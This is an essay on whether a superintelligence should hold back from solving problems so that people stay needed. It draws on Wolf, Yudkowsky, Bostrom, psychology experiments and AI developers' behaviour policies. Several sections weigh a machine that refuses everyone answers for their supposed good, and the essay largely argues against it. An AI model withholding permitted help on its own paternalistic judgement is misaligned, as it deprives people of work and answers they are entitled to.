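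Wolf then supposes that, unknown to Sisyphus, his stone scares away vultures that would otherwise spread terror and disease in a nearby community. People now need him, and he may protect more of them than most doctors do. She doesn't think this makes his life more meaningful, since he doesn't care about the people he protects. She has similar doubts about conscripted soldiers and assembly-line workers who know that their work is valuable but take no pride in it.

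Being needed isn't enough for a meaningful life, and on Wolf's account it isn't necessary either. She says that useful activities are, to that extent, better candidates for giving life meaning. But she also includes becoming an excellent runner, cellist or pastry chef, which a person can do even if nobody needs another one. An activity only has to have some value that doesn't depend entirely on the person's own interest in it.

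Her account is less comforting about a man who devotes his life to copying out *War and Peace* by hand. An extra copy may be worth something, but hardly enough to justify his time when any library has one. If a machine could supply every cure, house and design on request, a lot of human work would look like his. But part of Wolf's complaint is that he could be doing so many other things, and that part would be weaker if nothing urgent needed doing.

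A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare on an earlier essay of Wolf's, *The Meanings of Lives*, covers a case much closer to the strong conclusion. A scientist's life's work becomes useless because somebody else announces a breakthrough a few weeks before he would have finished. He loved something worthwhile and was good at it, but he turned out not to be needed. If his life has lost much of its meaning, a superintelligence could do the same to every scientist alive. Yet nobody thinks his rival should have withheld the breakthrough for his sake.

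*Is the desire for a meaningful life a selfless desire?* helps explain what he has lost. It argues that Wolf can explain why people want something valuable to exist, but not why they want a meaningful life, because wanting a meaningful life means wanting to produce the value oneself. In its example, two scientists, Andy and Beth, both hope to cure cancer, but there is only one source of funding. If Andy cared only about the cure, he would want Beth to get the money whenever her project was more promising. If he would still be disappointed when she got it, he also wants to find the cure himself.

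Even today, few people are needed in such a strict sense. If a nurse resigns, the hospital will usually find another, and the patients may hardly notice. She can still say that somebody had to do the work and that she did her share, which is perhaps enough for most people who want to be needed. But she couldn't say this if a superintelligence meant the hospital no longer needed any human nurses, and nothing in working life so far shows how people would cope with that.

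### Toys that came apart

Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008), in *Man's search for meaning*, measured how much people mind seeing their work undone. They paid 40 male students at Harvard to assemble 40-piece Lego figures called Bionicles. A student got $2.00 for his first figure and 11 cents less for each one after that, until the pay reached two cents, and he could stop whenever he liked. Half the students let their finished figures accumulate on the desk in front of them. For the other half, the experimenter took each figure apart while the student was building the next, then gave him the same pieces to build again.

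| | Figures kept on the desk | Figures taken apart |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 20 | 20 |
| Average number built | 10.6 | 7.2 |
| Average earnings | $14.40 | $11.52 |
| Pay per figure at which the median student stopped | $1.01 | $1.40 |

The task and the rates of pay were identical, so watching the experimenter take the figures apart raised the price of the median student's labour by about 40%. It also seems to have weakened the link between skill and persistence. Fast builders made more figures than slow ones when the figures stayed on the desk, but speed made no clear difference when the experimenter took them apart.

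In another experiment, 104 students at MIT searched sheets of letters for pairs of adjacent *s*'s. They earned 55 cents for the first sheet and five cents less for each further one. Some wrote their names on their sheets, which the experimenter looked over and filed, and they completed 9.0 sheets on average. Students whose sheets the experimenter put on a pile without looking completed 6.8, and those whose sheets the experimenter shredded completed 6.3. The difference between ignoring the work and shredding it was small enough to be due to chance, so a little attention from another person apparently mattered more than whether the sheets were kept.

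These experiments show that people dislike visible pointlessness, but they show little about being needed, because nobody needed the toy figures in either group. As Ariely and colleagues point out, none of the work was really pointless, since all the students were contributing to research. The experimenters needed the students whose figures they dismantled as much as those whose figures they left alone, but being needed did little to keep the first group building.

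The results partly support both sides. A row of useless toys was enough to keep students working for lower pay, which suggests that people can settle for much less than being needed. But a superintelligence that could make anything in seconds might constantly remind people that their work was unnecessary, and they might react like the students whose figures were taken apart. The experiments were too small and too short to settle the question. To test the wish to be needed, researchers could tell some builders that children in a hospital would get no toys except the ones they built, and tell others that a factory would send the children plenty of toys either way.

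A superintelligence could still learn something from the experimenter's behaviour. If a man spends a week building a garden wall, the superintelligence shouldn't rebuild it overnight to make it straighter.

### The lifeguard and the novice

If a superintelligence holds back from a problem it could solve because people want to be needed, it is like a lifeguard who sees a swimmer in trouble and stands by while a novice attempts the rescue.

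Suppose the lifeguard succeeds in 99% of rescues and the novice in 80%. If the novice fails and the lifeguard then goes in, he is late but still saves 85% of the swimmers she couldn't. If neither goes in, the swimmer drowns. If the novice goes first with the lifeguard as backup, the swimmer's chance of survival is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.97. The table shows how much difference the novice makes under three policies.

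| The lifeguard's policy | Swimmer survives if she tries | Swimmer survives if she doesn't | Difference she makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes in at once | 99% | 99% | None |
| Lets her try first, but goes in if she fails or doesn't try | 97% | 99% | −2 points |
| Never goes in | 80% | 0% | +80 points |

The novice is needed only if the lifeguard is willing to let the swimmer drown. If he merely lets the novice go first, the swimmer would be slightly safer if the novice stayed on the beach. The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Since the novice can't do better than the lifeguard, she can be badly needed only if the swimmer would be in serious danger without her.

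There is a good case that the lifeguard's contribution is still real. The swimmer is drowning, and if she pulls him out, he is alive because of her. She might have failed, and nobody steered the result. Many ordinary needs also exist only because someone else holds back. If she works on Tuesdays, swimmers need her that day because a better lifeguard has gone home. A trainee surgeon operates while a more experienced one watches, which may slightly increase the patient's risk.

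But the better lifeguard goes home because he is tired, and the surgeon holds back because patients will need somebody to operate after she retires. Neither does it to make another person feel needed. A superintelligence wouldn't get tired or retire, so it would have neither reason to leave the rescue to a novice. It would be creating the need for the novice's benefit. Even when the novice attempts the rescue, the swimmer's chance of survival is 19 percentage points lower, without anyone having asked him whether he minds.

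The novice should also object to the lifeguard holding back so that she can attempt the rescue. If she wants to save the swimmer for his own sake, she should want the lifeguard to go, because that gives the swimmer the best chance. If she would still rather go herself, she cares more about being the rescuer than about whether he is saved. The lifeguard could keep his ability secret, but then she would be like a child whose parents let her win. Holding the lifeguard back can let her make a real contribution, but it doesn't give her what an altruist wants, which is to help someone who has no better help available.

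A defender of the strong conclusion might suggest that a superintelligence hold back only when nobody will be harmed. The best candidates so far have been problems of this kind, such as a conjecture with no practical use. But they do very little for the wish to be needed, because a mathematician is hardly more needed than a chess player if nobody suffers for lack of the proof. The more a problem would make people needed, the worse it is to leave it unsolved. If people do suffer for lack of a proof, Yudkowsky's exception for the cancer cure applies, and the superintelligence should provide it.

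A superintelligence might be able to compromise by leaving only minor problems unsolved. For example, a town might enjoy having a bandstand without suffering much for lack of one, so a superintelligence could leave the townspeople to build it. They would be needed a little, and waiting for the music would do little harm. This may be a good idea, but it is unlikely to satisfy someone who wanted to be needed for something as serious as surgery.

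### When altruists run out of victims

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Higher Purpose*, asks what altruists would do in a world with nobody left to rescue. He first answers that he would sooner step in front of a train than ask for more victims to keep himself occupied. He considers an altruist's loss of purpose a small misfortune compared with that of a mother watching her child die. One reader quoted a similar thought from Greg Egan's story *Border Guards*, that a world without misery will never have another Gandhi or Mandela. The narrator counts this as a kind of loss, but asks whether a great leader would have condemned humanity to eternal misery for the sake of eternal heroism.

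Yudkowsky is also suspicious of the wish to be needed. He dislikes the advice that unhappy people should pick a cause to suit their personality, as they might pick curtains for the living room. He grants that people with a purpose in life report being happier, but presumes that a cause that does no good would make them just as happy. He thinks someone who looks for a purpose to feel useful is still thinking about herself. His example of a real purpose is that of a person who sees an old woman in the street, realises how many people die of old age every day, and sets out to do something about it.

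This seems a little harsh. One commenter replied that if a person takes up altruism for selfish reasons and comes to care about others, the care is no less real. Yudkowsky doesn't dismiss the loss either, since altruism is part of what he values in humanity and wants to save. He asks, "If you save everyone, have you obsoleted the will to save them?"

Yudkowsky describes the purpose of a friendly superintelligence as fixing every problem where fixing it immediately matters more than fixing it ourselves. This leaves room for problems that people should fix themselves, which gives some support to the claim that a superintelligence must leave problems unsolved. But by this test, the problems left to people are ones that can wait. A superintelligence would rescue a drowning swimmer, but it might leave a bandstand for people to fix.

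Yudkowsky thinks that altruists in utopia would still have friends and family to care about, and ideals such as truth, art and freedom. They would have to get used to having no solvable problem so urgent that it didn't matter whether a person or a machine solved it. He calls this a major change but declines to discuss it, because nobody lives in that world yet. He advises anyone who wants to remember saving a life to save one now. A reader went further and suggested that egotists should collect "good guy points" instead of money, because nobody will be able to earn more of these points after utopia arrives.

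His list answers the fear that people would have nothing to care about but themselves. It is less clear that it gives them anyone who needs them. A person can love truth or art without anyone needing them to, and the machine might find the truths and paint the pictures faster. Freedom comes closer to making people needed, at least if it includes self-government. A town that governs itself needs its citizens to attend meetings and argue about the budget. If a machine made every decision for them, however wisely, they would no longer be governing themselves. No single citizen is indispensable, but the town needs enough of them to turn up, roughly as a hospital needs nurses today.

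Friends and family can need somebody without being in danger. A reader called Abigail wrote that she enjoyed serving others, but that if nobody needed rescuing, she could entertain them. She might sing something simple, not especially well, and give one other person a moment's pleasure. A machine could sing better, so her plan depends on somebody wanting to hear her in particular.

### Needs that only one person can meet

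Bostrom thinks that wants of this kind could give people natural purposes even when machines can do everything else. In the Clearer Thinking interview he imagines two people, A and B. A wants B's wishes to be fulfilled, and B wants A to do a certain thing without help. A then has a reason to do it without a machine, because A's doing it is part of what B wants. If a mother wants her son to visit on Sunday, for example, a machine can't make the visit for him.

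Traditions can work in the same way. Bostrom says that some would not really continue if robots performed the rituals. His interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, gives the example of a wedding guest who has an AI write her speech. Even if the speech is very good, the couple may be disappointed because they wanted her to put some thought into it. A promise to do something oneself can have the same effect. Bostrom suspects there are many such "quiet values", among them honouring one's ancestors and giving one's life a beautiful shape. He compares them to stars, which are there all day but visible only after sunset. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, a review of his book, lists increasing the "interestingness" of the universe among its other suggestions.

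These purposes pass the test that the lifeguard's arrangement failed. If the son stays at home, his mother's Sunday is worse, and no machine can fix that by taking his place. The superintelligence could cure her arthritis, cook the lunch and drive him there without changing this, so *V*₁ − *V*₀ is positive even though it has left nothing unsolved.

Bostrom also suggests giving a friend a purpose by deliberately adopting a wish that only the friend can fulfil, though he admits that his two-person case is "a bit hokey". This resembles the lifeguard's arranged need, but it is fairer because the person who adopts the wish risks her own happiness, whereas the lifeguard risked the swimmer's life. It may still not be very convincing as a purpose. If the son learned that his mother had talked herself into missing him so that he would have something to do, he might feel more like a patient than a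 son, so the purpose is better if she simply misses him.

A superintelligence might still compete with the son for his mother's affection. Greenberg says that one of his friends would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, but that she no longer feels this way about all her friends. Bostrom agrees that if AI became better company than people, people would lose one of the ways they are useful to each other. An AI could replace the son if his mother wants only a good listener, but not if she wants him in particular. A superintelligence might therefore have a reason not to make itself too charming, which would not require it to leave any problem unsolved.

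Wolf's examples suggest that many people do want care from a particular person. She visits her brother in hospital, though the room is drab and he is irritable and in pain, and she stays up sewing a butterfly costume for her daughter. A machine could treat her brother and sew better wings. He might recover just as fast without her visits, but he wouldn't get to see his sister.

This kind of need is smaller than the one a surgeon meets. She could save strangers who would never have chosen her and whose survival didn't depend on liking her, and a Sunday visit doesn't replace that. She may have to live with the loss, or she may eventually want something else.

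Personal needs would also be very unevenly shared. Someone with a large family and many friends might be in constant demand. A bus driver who lives alone may have no one who wants him in particular, but forty people rely on him to get them to work every morning. If a machine drove the bus, he would lose the only need he meets. The machine could introduce him to his neighbours and help him get on with them, but it couldn't make him needed, because one of them would have to miss him when he wasn't there.

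## Whether the machine or the people should do the holding back

A superintelligence sometimes has good reason to leave a problem unsolved. For example, it shouldn't straighten a man's garden wall overnight, and it might well leave alone a puzzle that hundreds of volunteers are enjoying and nobody needs solved. But people can also turn help down. If they can do this well enough by themselves, the superintelligence could offer everyone help with everything, and anyone who wanted to keep a problem for themselves could decline.

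Suppose a thousand mathematicians study a certain family of equations and want to go on studying it without help. A superintelligence could settle every open question about these equations in an afternoon. The mathematicians could go without its help in three ways:

- Each of them declines it. The machine answers anyone who asks, and each mathematician decides for herself whether to ask.
- They agree as a group to decline it. They found a society whose members promise not to ask, and whose journal won't print a machine's proofs.
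- The machine refuses everyone. It won't solve these equations for a mathematician, an engineer or a curious child.

| | Each person declines | The group agrees to decline | The machine refuses everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who goes without the answers | Whoever chooses to | Members, including any who voted against the rule | Everybody, including people who have never heard of the equations |
| Who can change their mind | Each person, at any time | A member by leaving, or the society by a vote | Nobody, unless the machine's rules allow it |
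| What it protects | Her own chance to work out the answer | Fair competition and credit among members | A problem that is open for the whole world |

If each mathematician decides for herself, the problems are unlikely to stay open for long. Say there are 1,000 mathematicians, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of giving in each year, and whoever gives in publishes what she learns. The chance that nobody has given in after *t* years is 0.999 to the power 1,000*t*, which is 37% after one year and less than 1% after five, although about 99.5% of the mathematicians will have kept their resolution for those five years. Individual restraint therefore does very little to protect discoveries that are new to the world, though it can protect those that are new to a person.

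An agreement can't stop outsiders from asking the machine for solutions either. A rule against chess programs only has to bind the players, because a spectator who uses one doesn't change the result of the game. But an outsider who got a proof from the machine would solve the problem for everyone. The society could keep its problems open only by persuading the machine to refuse outsiders too, which would impose its preference on people who never joined the agreement.

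Leaving a group may also be harder than the table suggests. *The Amish* (Kraybill, Johnson-Weiner and Nolt, 2013) describes how Amish church districts in North America decide together which technologies to accept. Many forbid a telephone in the house but allow one in a shed. Members can leave, but their families may shun them if they do so after baptism. Children live under the rules before they are old enough to choose, and more than four in five eventually join. They may join because the life is good, or because they would otherwise lose nearly everyone they know.

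### The shortcut in the corner of the eye

I think there are two especially good arguments against leaving restraint to individuals. The first is that an available shortcut affects even someone who never takes it.

In *Harmful Options*, a December 2008 post, Yudkowsky argues that extra options can hurt a mind with limited time, because it has to spend some of that time examining each one. The intuition that an extra option can't hurt, since you can always ignore it, holds for an ideally rational agent. He remarks that anyone could write an invincible chess program in one line of code if the winning move were the only legal one.

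People also feel losses roughly twice as strongly as gains, so Yudkowsky expects a diner who picks one dessert out of fourteen to enjoy it less than one who picks from two, because she has given up thirteen others. (This overstates her loss, since she could have eaten only one of the thirteen.) He also recalls an experiment in which people who refused a cookie did worse on later mental tests than people who ate it or never saw one. However, *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) tested in 23 laboratories whether self-control on one task weakens it on the next, and found an average effect close to zero among 2,141 participants.

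Yudkowsky's main example doesn't rely on either finding. He imagines a computer game with a side corridor that bypasses all the enemies and leads straight to the goal, where the player still gets everything she would have earned on the way. The corridor is always visible. He suspects that the game would be less fun even for a player who never used the corridor, because at every fight she would know there was an easier path. He also imagines a devil who makes a man miserable just by offering him wishes, even though the man never accepts any.

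Players who have met something like the corridor give mixed reports. One reader said that the ventilation shafts in *Deus Ex: Human Revolution* are almost exactly this, since they bypass nearly every obstacle, and that they undermine an otherwise well-designed game. Another played *Skyrim* on a hard setting he could lower at any time. He was tempted to lower it after every difficult battle, but still found the game more satisfying that way. A third most enjoyed choosing when nearly all the options were plainly bad, because rejecting them felt like good judgement.

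### What the choice-overload studies can show

Psychologists have studied a related problem, called choice overload, in which people do worse with more options. In the best-known experiment, from *When Choice Is Demotivating* (Iyengar and Lepper, 2000), grocery shoppers could taste jams from a display of either 24 or 6. About 3% of those who stopped at the large display later bought a jar, compared with 30% at the small one.

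Choice overload doesn't appear reliably. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of almost exactly zero. But the results varied a lot between experiments, so large assortments might help in some circumstances and harm in others. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *Choice Overload*, looked for those circumstances in 99 observations from 7,202 participants and found that more options tend to cause trouble when the options are hard to compare, the task is difficult, people don't know what they want, or they have to choose something instead of just browsing.

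We can't learn much about the corridor from either meta-analysis. The experiments mostly compare a few options with many of the same kind, whereas the corridor is a single extra option that is very easy to understand. By Chernev and colleagues' criteria, it should hardly overload a player who knows she wants to play the game properly. She would complain instead that it makes the fights feel optional. The experiments also measure things like purchases, satisfaction and regret when people choose jam or chocolate, not whether a long effort still feels worthwhile. A more direct test would give two groups the same hard puzzle, put a sealed envelope with the solution on one group's table, and compare how much each group enjoyed the puzzle and how long they stayed with it.

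Even if Yudkowsky is right about the corridor, the machine could close it only for people who ask. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) tested a comparable lock in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*. They offered 710 customers of a Philippine bank a savings account that blocked withdrawals until the customer reached a date or an amount they had chosen. About 28% accepted. After a year, average savings among everyone offered the account, including those who declined, had grown by some 80 percentage points more than in a control group. The lock evidently helped without being forced on anyone. But most customers turned it down, perhaps including some who would have benefited, so a defender of stricter restraint could say that voluntary locks miss many of the people who need them.

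### Competition among people who abstain

Locking herself out of the machine won't help a mathematician whose rivals can still use it. Suppose Ada and Ben are competing for one university post. Each values the post at 10 and the pleasure of doing their own mathematics at 4. If both use the machine, or neither does, each has an even chance of the post, and that chance is worth 5. If only one of them uses it, that person publishes far more and gets the post.

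| | Ben abstains | Ben uses the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Ada abstains | Ada 9, Ben 9 | Ada 4, Ben 10 |
| Ada uses the machine | Ada 10, Ben 4 | Ada 5, Ben 5 |

Whatever Ben does, Ada gets one point more by using the machine, and the same is true of Ben. So they both use it and get 5 each, although they would each get 9 if both abstained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and neither can escape it by abstaining alone.

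If the post is worth *P* and the pleasure of one's own work is worth *F*, a candidate does better by using the machine whenever *F* is less than *P*/2. With a hundred candidates and the original values, only two would use it. Each could expect 5, more than the 4 from working by hand, but a third user would reduce each share to 3.3. The other 98 would therefore do better to keep working by hand, enjoying their work but losing any prospect of the post.

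The economist Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) describes professional ice hockey players who went without helmets, partly because a helmet might put them at a slight disadvantage. Many of them would have welcomed a rule that made everybody wear one, because they needed the disadvantage to be shared, not removed. The National Hockey League introduced such a rule for new players in 1979.

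Ada and Ben could also agree to a penalty. If the average penalty for using the machine is more than one point, abstaining becomes the better choice in both columns of the table. With a 10-point penalty, the society would have to catch just over one user in ten. Catching them could be difficult, because a proof doesn't show whether a person or the machine found it, but the machine could help by declining requests from members who had asked it to refuse them. It would then be enforcing Ada and Ben's promise to each other without restricting anyone else.

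A superintelligence might also make the competition less fierce. Today Ada may need the post to pay her rent. If the machine gave everyone a good living, the post might be worth only 6 to her, and abstaining would then be better whatever Ben did. But machines can't make prestige plentiful in the same way. If Ada cares very much about being the leading expert on these equations, she will still want to beat Ben even if her housing is free.

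### Liberty and the people who need the answer

There is a good case for letting groups make binding agreements and for having a machine help them keep those agreements. The case for a machine that refuses everyone is much weaker, because it has to answer the objections of people who never wanted to abstain.

Some object on grounds of liberty. Alicorn observes that if people in a utopia can't have something, they will know that this is "somebody's fault". A climber has nobody to resent for a cliff, but if a machine could easily answer a question and won't, the person asking is stuck because a programmer had a theory about what would be good for her. Alicorn thinks a utopia can be frightening and still be good, but finds one that disappoints people "terribly sad".

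A reader of *Harmful Options* asked who you would trust to remove your choices, and whether they could be justified in doing it even if you didn't trust them. According to one reply, adults are very rarely justified in removing the choices of other adults who haven't chosen to trust them. Parents are an exception, because they know far more than their children, have evolved to care about them, and have a long record of raising them fairly successfully. A well-meaning superintelligence would easily know far more than the people it overruled and, by assumption, would care about them. But it would have no record at first, which is a reason for it to be more reluctant than a parent to overrule anyone.

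A superintelligence that kept people from reading a proof would have less excuse than a parent who takes away matches. A child with matches might burn the house down, whereas reading a proof hurts nobody. *31 Laws of Fun* suggests that even with dangerous things, stopping people may be too much interference once they have grown strong enough to "shoot off their feet without external help".

Others object because they need the answer. In 1917 the Austrian mathematician Johann Radon showed how to reconstruct a function from its integrals along straight lines. Hardly anybody had a practical use for this until half a century later, when it became the mathematics behind the CT scanner, which builds a picture of the inside of a body from X-rays sent through it along many lines. The physicist Allan Cormack, who shared a Nobel Prize for his part in developing the scanner, had to work out his own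 solution because he didn't know about Radon's.

If a society of mathematicians had persuaded a machine to keep this problem open for them, patients would have been harmed, most of them not yet born when the society voted. Neither group would have known. Under the other two arrangements, an engineer who needed the theorem could have asked for it. The patients' objection therefore counts against refusal by the machine but hardly applies to the other two.

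The mathematicians could make the more modest request that the machine refuse everyone for ten years, except when a result would relieve suffering, and that the public be able to end the arrangement early. The exception would sometimes hint at an answer, because announcing that hospitals need a certain conjecture suggests that it is true. But other people would lose very little, and they could change their minds. The mathematicians would still need everyone who had to wait to agree, and a society of a thousand people can't agree on behalf of the rest of the world.

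### Why CEV doesn't start with restraint

Coherent extrapolated volition is meant to find out what humanity as a whole would want, so it offers one way to decide whether a machine should refuse everyone. In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky distinguishes the "initial dynamic" from a "Nice Place To Live". The initial dynamic is the procedure that programmers write and the machine starts with. A Nice Place To Live is a world that this procedure might eventually produce if people wanted to live in it.

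In his sketch of the nice place, the machine holds back a good deal. It chooses a small set of background rules and doesn't optimise every detail of individual lives. People can understand, predict and use these rules, and can learn them all in a reasonable time. The rules seem like the behaviour of nature, not legal regulations. One of today's background rules is that everybody grows old, weakens and dies, which he calls the diametric opposite of what he would prefer.

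Yudkowsky insists on keeping these features out of the initial dynamic for several reasons. They are guesses, and each guess is another chance of error. They are means to an end, and a decent procedure ought to be able to derive them. Removing a built-in feature also tends to be harder than adding one later. Finally, the features would make the machine more complicated to build, they matter only if humanity chooses to live in a world of this kind, and he thinks they are too much fun to speculate about.

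He admits that he confused the two purposes himself when he first wrote the paper, and he left the correction in the final text. He even reclassified his rules about how much agreement the machine needs before it acts, which he came to regard as part of the nice place.

Suppose programmers built in a rule that the machine must always leave some branch of mathematics to humans. If people later hated the rule, the machine would go on enforcing it against their wishes. Yudkowsky wants a procedure that predicts this kind of regret, so that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". The procedure could also revise any rule it produced. Under CEV, a superintelligence might still leave problems unsolved, but only because people would want that on reflection.

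His provisional rules suggest how the mathematicians would fare. A strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity can outweigh a weak and confused one of 60%, and preventing a narrow outcome takes less agreement than steering humanity towards one. That favours a small group that passionately wants to keep one family of equations. But strong opposition also counts heavily, and he thinks it should be easier to block an agreement than to create one. The engineers and patients would therefore probably prevail wherever they needed the answers. A request that the machine leave only the mathematicians alone should meet almost no opposition.

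He also calls wishes that contradict themselves "muddled". His example is a person who wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain indignantly if he didn't. A mathematician who would be furious if the machine refused her a proof, but sorry as soon as she had read it, also has a muddled wish. The machine would have to give that wish less weight or find out more about what she wanted.

One weakness in this approach is that starting without restraint isn't entirely neutral. A machine that withholds a proof today can publish it tomorrow, but it can't make people forget a proof it has published. If it solved every open problem in its first week, before working out what people wanted, it would have made the decision for them. The worry about steps that are hard to undo therefore supports a short delay as well as a short list of built-in rules. The delay shouldn't extend to cancer, where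 waiting is irreversible for the patients who die, but number theory could wait until the machine had asked people. CEV leaves some room for this, since the machine is supposed to keep options open where it can't predict what humanity will decide.

### How developers handle reliance now

Companies that build AI already have to decide when it should hold back, though usually when it is helping with homework or computer code. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It states, "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection." Claude should therefore just provide code to a user who wants it but doesn't want to learn how to write it. That changes when the user wants "to improve their own abilities", or when Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest.

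This is close to CEV on a very small scale, because both appeal to what people would want if they thought about it. In both, the difficulty is that the machine does some of that thinking for them. Askell and colleagues try to limit this by telling Claude not to make too many assumptions about what a user "really" wants, and by describing paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. In the mathematicians' example, this would mean that the machine helps by default and each person may ask it to stop.

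Anthropic also lets businesses and other organisations that build products on Claude restrict what it does for their users. A school could set up a tutor that never gives final answers, and its pupils couldn't lift the restriction. Unlike Ada and Ben, the pupils haven't agreed to this, but schools make most of their rules without their pupils' agreement.

OpenAI relies more explicitly on instructions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. The company wants them to follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec, its public document on how the models should behave, and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, "because we value human autonomy and intellectual freedom". A model that refused to prove theorems because it had decided that mathematicians were happier without them would be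 doing what this policy is meant to prevent.

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) aimed to "maximize users’ autonomy" as far as was safe and feasible. It combined some fixed rules with defaults that users or developers could override. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update to the *Model Spec* on 18 August 2026 clarified, among other things, what sort of relational interactions are appropriate for teenagers. Like the reply about parents and children, the update treats the young as a special case.

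Anthropic and OpenAI both pay attention to people who rely on AI for more than answers. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* distinguishes somebody who asks Claude whether to send a message now from somebody who delegates all their decisions to it. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognise when a person treats it as a main source of emotional support, and to encourage contact with other people and professional help. Offering this encouragement unprompted is easier to justify than withholding a theorem, because ChatGPT can keep talking to the person while it suggests calling a friend.

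Study modes come closest to a machine that holds back when asked. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in July 2025. It takes students through a problem with questions and hints instead of giving the answer, much like the hint-giving tutor in the Turkish experiment. Anthropic and Google introduced similar modes for Claude and Gemini the same year. When ChatGPT's study mode launched, students could turn it off at any point in a conversation, and parents and schools had no way to lock it on.

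This respects the student's liberty, but she can still see the corridor. It also leaves her in Ada's position if the teacher ranks the class by homework, since students who switch study mode off will hand in better work. The teacher can deal with that by counting only an exam that everyone sits without a phone. That rule lasts for an afternoon and applies only to the people in the room, who can ask ChatGPT for the answers on the way home.
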